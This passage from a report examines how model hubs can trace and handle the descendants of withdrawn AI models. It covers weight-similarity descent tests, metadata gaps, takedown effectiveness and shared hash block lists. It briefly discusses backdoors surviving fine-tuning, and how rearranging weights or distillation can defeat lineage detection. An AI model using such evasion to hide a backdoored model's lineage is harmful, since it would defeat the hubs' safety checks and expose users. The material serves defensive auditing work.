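| Merged it with other models | Fails | Few or none match | May find the parents if the hub knows which models to compare |
| Trained a new model on its answers | Fails | None match | Fails |

Training a new model on an old one's answers is called distillation. The new model learns to behave like the old one but inherits none of its weights, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection.

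### What parentage records cover

A hub can also look up which models declare the withdrawn one as their parent. Hugging Face's model card has an optional field for this, which nobody verifies. In March 2026 only 25.8 per cent of the site's 2,751,212 model repositories had usable information about the model family, according to Lan and colleagues. Popular models had it more often, but 54.3 per cent of the most-downloaded fifth still lacked it. Some of the existing entries are wrong because users copy them from other repositories.

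An original model has no parent to declare, so a missing entry isn't always a gap. But Lan and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned models made up 99.6 per cent of all models on the hub by 2025, so most missing entries probably are gaps.

The text of a model card can identify some of the missing parents. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models whose cards had lost the structured field. A simple program took the first model name in the remaining text as the parent, and was right for about 54 per cent of the models. This method cannot work on models without a card, and in 2025 only 67.04 per cent of Hugging Face's models had one, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

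*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports 35,101 links between parent and child models when its dataset contained only explicitly declared methods of reuse, such as fine-tuning, and 141,669, about four times as many, after the researchers filled in missing information. The added links are inferences, so a hub could use them to decide which models to check but shouldn't remove a model because of one.

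### Testing whether one model descends from another

Descent tests work because fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only slightly. Two models trained separately from different random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and behave alike.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned this into a tool that anyone can run. It reads blocks of weights from the same positions in both models and calculates their cosine similarity. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the sampled weights of one model and b₁, b₂ and so on are those of the other, the similarity is

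Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

The result is close to 1 if the two sets of weights follow the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this measure with three others, including how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes about two minutes.

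Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on models whose makers had documented the parent. It ranked the right parent first for all 13 models in the main test and wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, however, a tool that wrongly matched 2.8 per cent of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect result. If a hub had 10,000 unrelated models with the same layout as a withdrawn one, that error rate would produce about 280 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so theirs reports "suggestive, not conclusive" when the evidence is weak.

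The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the weights of the parents, the merged weights y are approximately

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

The maker of Monarch-7B, a merged model, had published its parents' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool needs a list of possible parents, which suits a withdrawal because the hub already knows to include the withdrawn model.

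The method fails on some changes, such as adding layers. SOLAR-10.7B, built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, produced no match. An uploader who deliberately rearranges the weights can also defeat most of the tool's measures. Thakur and Khoury's test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) withstood the rearrangements they tried, as long as the rearranged model still behaved the same. On two groups of small models, it separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants from independent and distilled models without error. In a case study of public models, it correctly classified three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated.

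Both tests compare complete language models. Most of the files that moved from Civitai were image adapters, which would need a separate test.

When a company offers a model only through a website, outsiders can't read its weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by their output instead. Among 32 models with documented relationships, more closely related models tended to produce more similar output, but the researchers don't treat this as proof of exact descent. Two models can also produce similar output because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

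Casper and colleagues warn that mapping the ancestry of a whole hub would take millions of comparisons between models, while thousands of new models may arrive each day. After a withdrawal, the hub needs far fewer comparisons, because it only has to compare other models with the withdrawn one. Hugging Face grew by roughly 2,000 model repositories a day between March and November 2026. If the hub spent two minutes on each, three computers could record the measurements that modelDNA needs. At the same speed, 100 computers would need about 45 days for the 3.27 million existing repositories. The measurements take up about 1.5 megabytes per model, or 5 terabytes in all, and the hub could reuse them for every later withdrawal.

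### A procedure for descendants

After withdrawing a model, the hub could deal with its descendants in five steps:

1. Record exactly what is wrong, which revision has the fault, and whether the fault is in the loading code, the chat template, the weights or the legal right to distribute the model.
2. List the known derivatives. Search for matching hashes, declared parents and mentions in model cards, then run a descent test on models with the same layout. Mark how each derivative got onto the list, since a matching hash is much stronger evidence than a mention in a card.
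3. Ask whether this fault can pass to each type of derivative. If it can, check the most used ones first.
4. Quarantine a derivative if a check confirms a dangerous fault, or if the fault could do serious harm while the check is under way. Put a warning on it if it might have the fault but nobody has checked yet. Leave it alone if the fault can't have passed on.
5. Tell the owner of each affected derivative what the hub found and how to contest it. Remove the warning when a check clears the model, and say which check it was.

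The answer in step 3 depends on why the hub withdrew the parent.

If the parent's files attacked users' computers, the hub should look for the attack in each derivative's files. A malicious pickle file need not affect a fine-tune that someone has saved in the safetensors format, but the fine-tune's chat template and any scripts still need checking. These checks take little enough compute to run on every derivative. If the files are clean, the hub can keep hosting the derivative even though its parent was malicious.

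A backdoor in the weights is harder to rule out. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 and one of its fine-tunes. Weights that change so little could easily keep a backdoor, although the similarity doesn't show that they do. The hub should warn users of every likely descendant, try the known trigger on each one and quarantine those that respond. A descendant that doesn't respond may still have a weakened backdoor that responds to a slightly different trigger, so the hub should report only that the known trigger had no effect.

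If the problem is unlawful training data, testing a derivative cannot settle whether its publisher may distribute it. A group of safety experts reported in IEEE Spectrum that the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face, apparently because they had asked why companies hosted models that might have been trained on images of child sexual abuse. Related models remained in wide use. Wang and colleagues found 4,812 models built on Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, counting only those advertised for prohibited uses.

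Many of those derivatives are adapters, which the law could treat differently from fine-tuned or merged models because they contain none of the base model's weights. The hub needs legal advice on each type of derivative. It can publish a notice in the meantime, and it should quarantine the derivatives if a court or regulator says the ban covers them.

The hub may also have removed a model because of what it was made to do, as with an adapter that imitates a particular woman. If someone merges that adapter into a larger model, the merged model still imitates her, so the hub should usually remove it too. The general image model used to train the adapter wasn't made for that purpose, so the hub has no reason to remove it on this ground.

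When a publisher withdraws its own release, the derivatives often have nothing wrong with them. If the company uploaded the wrong version, a note on the derivatives' pages is enough. If the company breached the licence of a model it built on, that licence may also bind the people who built on the release. The hub should send them the relevant clause and give them time to respond, since they may have relied in good faith on the licence shown on the parent's page. Leaked weights are a harder case, because the publisher never gave anyone permission to distribute them, and a valid legal complaint may apply to every derivative that contains them.

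### Whether takedowns are futile

Cui and colleagues conclude that harmful models are difficult to remove from the internet after publication, and that hubs should concentrate on preventing their release. Casper and colleagues agree that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies, but add that a model becomes much less accessible when a hub stops serving it. The two groups disagree mainly about who a takedown is supposed to stop.

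Determined users organised the Civitai archive within weeks, and people can use its index to find banned models. A copy can also outlast a takedown without any organised effort, like the malicious GGUF model that was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had removed it. Hosted services can also keep models available after a takedown. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for models from their study in the catalogues of two companies that run image models for paying customers, and 1,517 of these matched models listed on the archive.

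Casual users are less likely to find a copy. Someone who browses Hugging Face or searches it for a celebrity's name won't find a file called "Test model" unless they know that the archive exists. According to Cui and colleagues, most people who asked for images on the 4chan board lacked the skill to make them and depended on a small group of producers, the most active of whom made 780 images and videos. Removing a model may therefore keep new people from becoming producers, but the existing producers can still supply everyone else.

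The effect of a takedown also depends on the type of model. An adapter made to imitate one person is useful mainly against that person, usually a celebrity because training requires many photographs. But 55.8 per cent of the images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified showed people who weren't celebrities. General tools can now make a fake from a single photograph, so in those cases there may be no adapter to take down.

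Hubs have also made it easier than necessary for removed models to stay available. The archive's volunteers relied on Hugging Face for much of their storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 repositories there, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Of the archive's models with a direct download link, 36 per cent had at least one link to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed those repositories, the links would fail until somebody uploaded the files again, but the archive's other links would still work.

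Uploading is similarly concentrated. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 2,804 users had uploaded all the models labelled as celebrities on Civitai, and one user had uploaded 975 of them. Closing a prolific uploader's account would probably do more than deleting files one at a time, though Hugging Face apparently left many such accounts open for a year.

Pressure on several hubs at once also makes re-uploading harder. Tensor.Art, another site for image models, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities after payment companies objected. Makers of these models were running out of easy places to host them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

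These findings suggest that takedowns reduce casual use, but apparently nobody has measured by how much. Wang and colleagues give average downloads of 1,549 for the models on Civitai, 699 on Hugging Face and 23,023 on the archive. These averages describe different models, and the archive's counter may include downloads from the original sites. A better study would identify files by hash and compare their monthly downloads before a takedown with those of every known copy afterwards. Civitai and Hugging Face have the records to do this for the 5,000 models that moved between them.

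A modest reduction in access is worth more for some harms than for others. Each person who doesn't find an adapter can't use it against the woman it imitates, and each blocked download of malware may spare a victim. But if a model could help with a single catastrophic attack, cutting off thousands of casual users matters much less when one capable attacker has a copy. To prevent that, the hub would have had to act before release. Cui and colleagues' advice would favour this, though their evidence is about sexual images.

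### Shared block lists

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs exchange the hashes of models they remove and track copies on each other's sites. This would have suited the Civitai migration, because the archivists uploaded the original files. Civitai could have sent Hugging Face the hashes of the 50,000 deleted models, and Hugging Face could have used them to find copies already on its site and to check new uploads. The entries could use the same format as the hash-keyed status lists that would warn people who already hold a copy.

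The main danger is that if all hubs blocked whatever any of them removed, the strictest rules would apply everywhere. The sexualised poses in Wang and colleagues' largest category would disappear from Civitai and Hugging Face, which allow them, because three other hubs ban them. A hub that has to obey one government's censorship could also spread that censorship to other hubs.

An automatic shared list would also spread mistakes and uneven enforcement. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face removed models of Xi Jinping singing while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. With such a list, other hubs would have removed the Xi models too, and an uploader who won an appeal would have had to win it again on every site.

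People could also abuse a shared list. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models so that sites with strict political moderation would remove unauthorised copies. If such a site then reported the file's hash to other hubs, those hubs would block the developers' original as well. A malicious rival could use the same method to get somebody else's model blocked.

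Hubs can limit these risks by sharing the reason and evidence for each removal and letting the hub that receives them decide what to do. Confirmed malware could be an exception, because every hub prohibits it and a mistake is easy to check. For an adapter that imitates a real person, a reviewer would apply the receiving hub's own rule. Licence disputes need only a notice, since the complaint may apply in one country and not in another. Each entry should name the organisation that examined the file, so that five hubs copying one report don't look like five independent findings. A reversal should reach every hub that received the original entry.

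Whether the list should be public also depends on the reason for removal. Publishing malware hashes lets users check their own files, but publishing the hashes of banned adapters would help people look for copies in the archive's index, which can be searched by hash. Hubs should therefore share the adapter list only with each other, publish the number of entries and the rules for inclusion, and let uploaders ask whether a particular file is on it. This would make unfair removals harder for outsiders to spot, so an independent auditor would need access to the full list.
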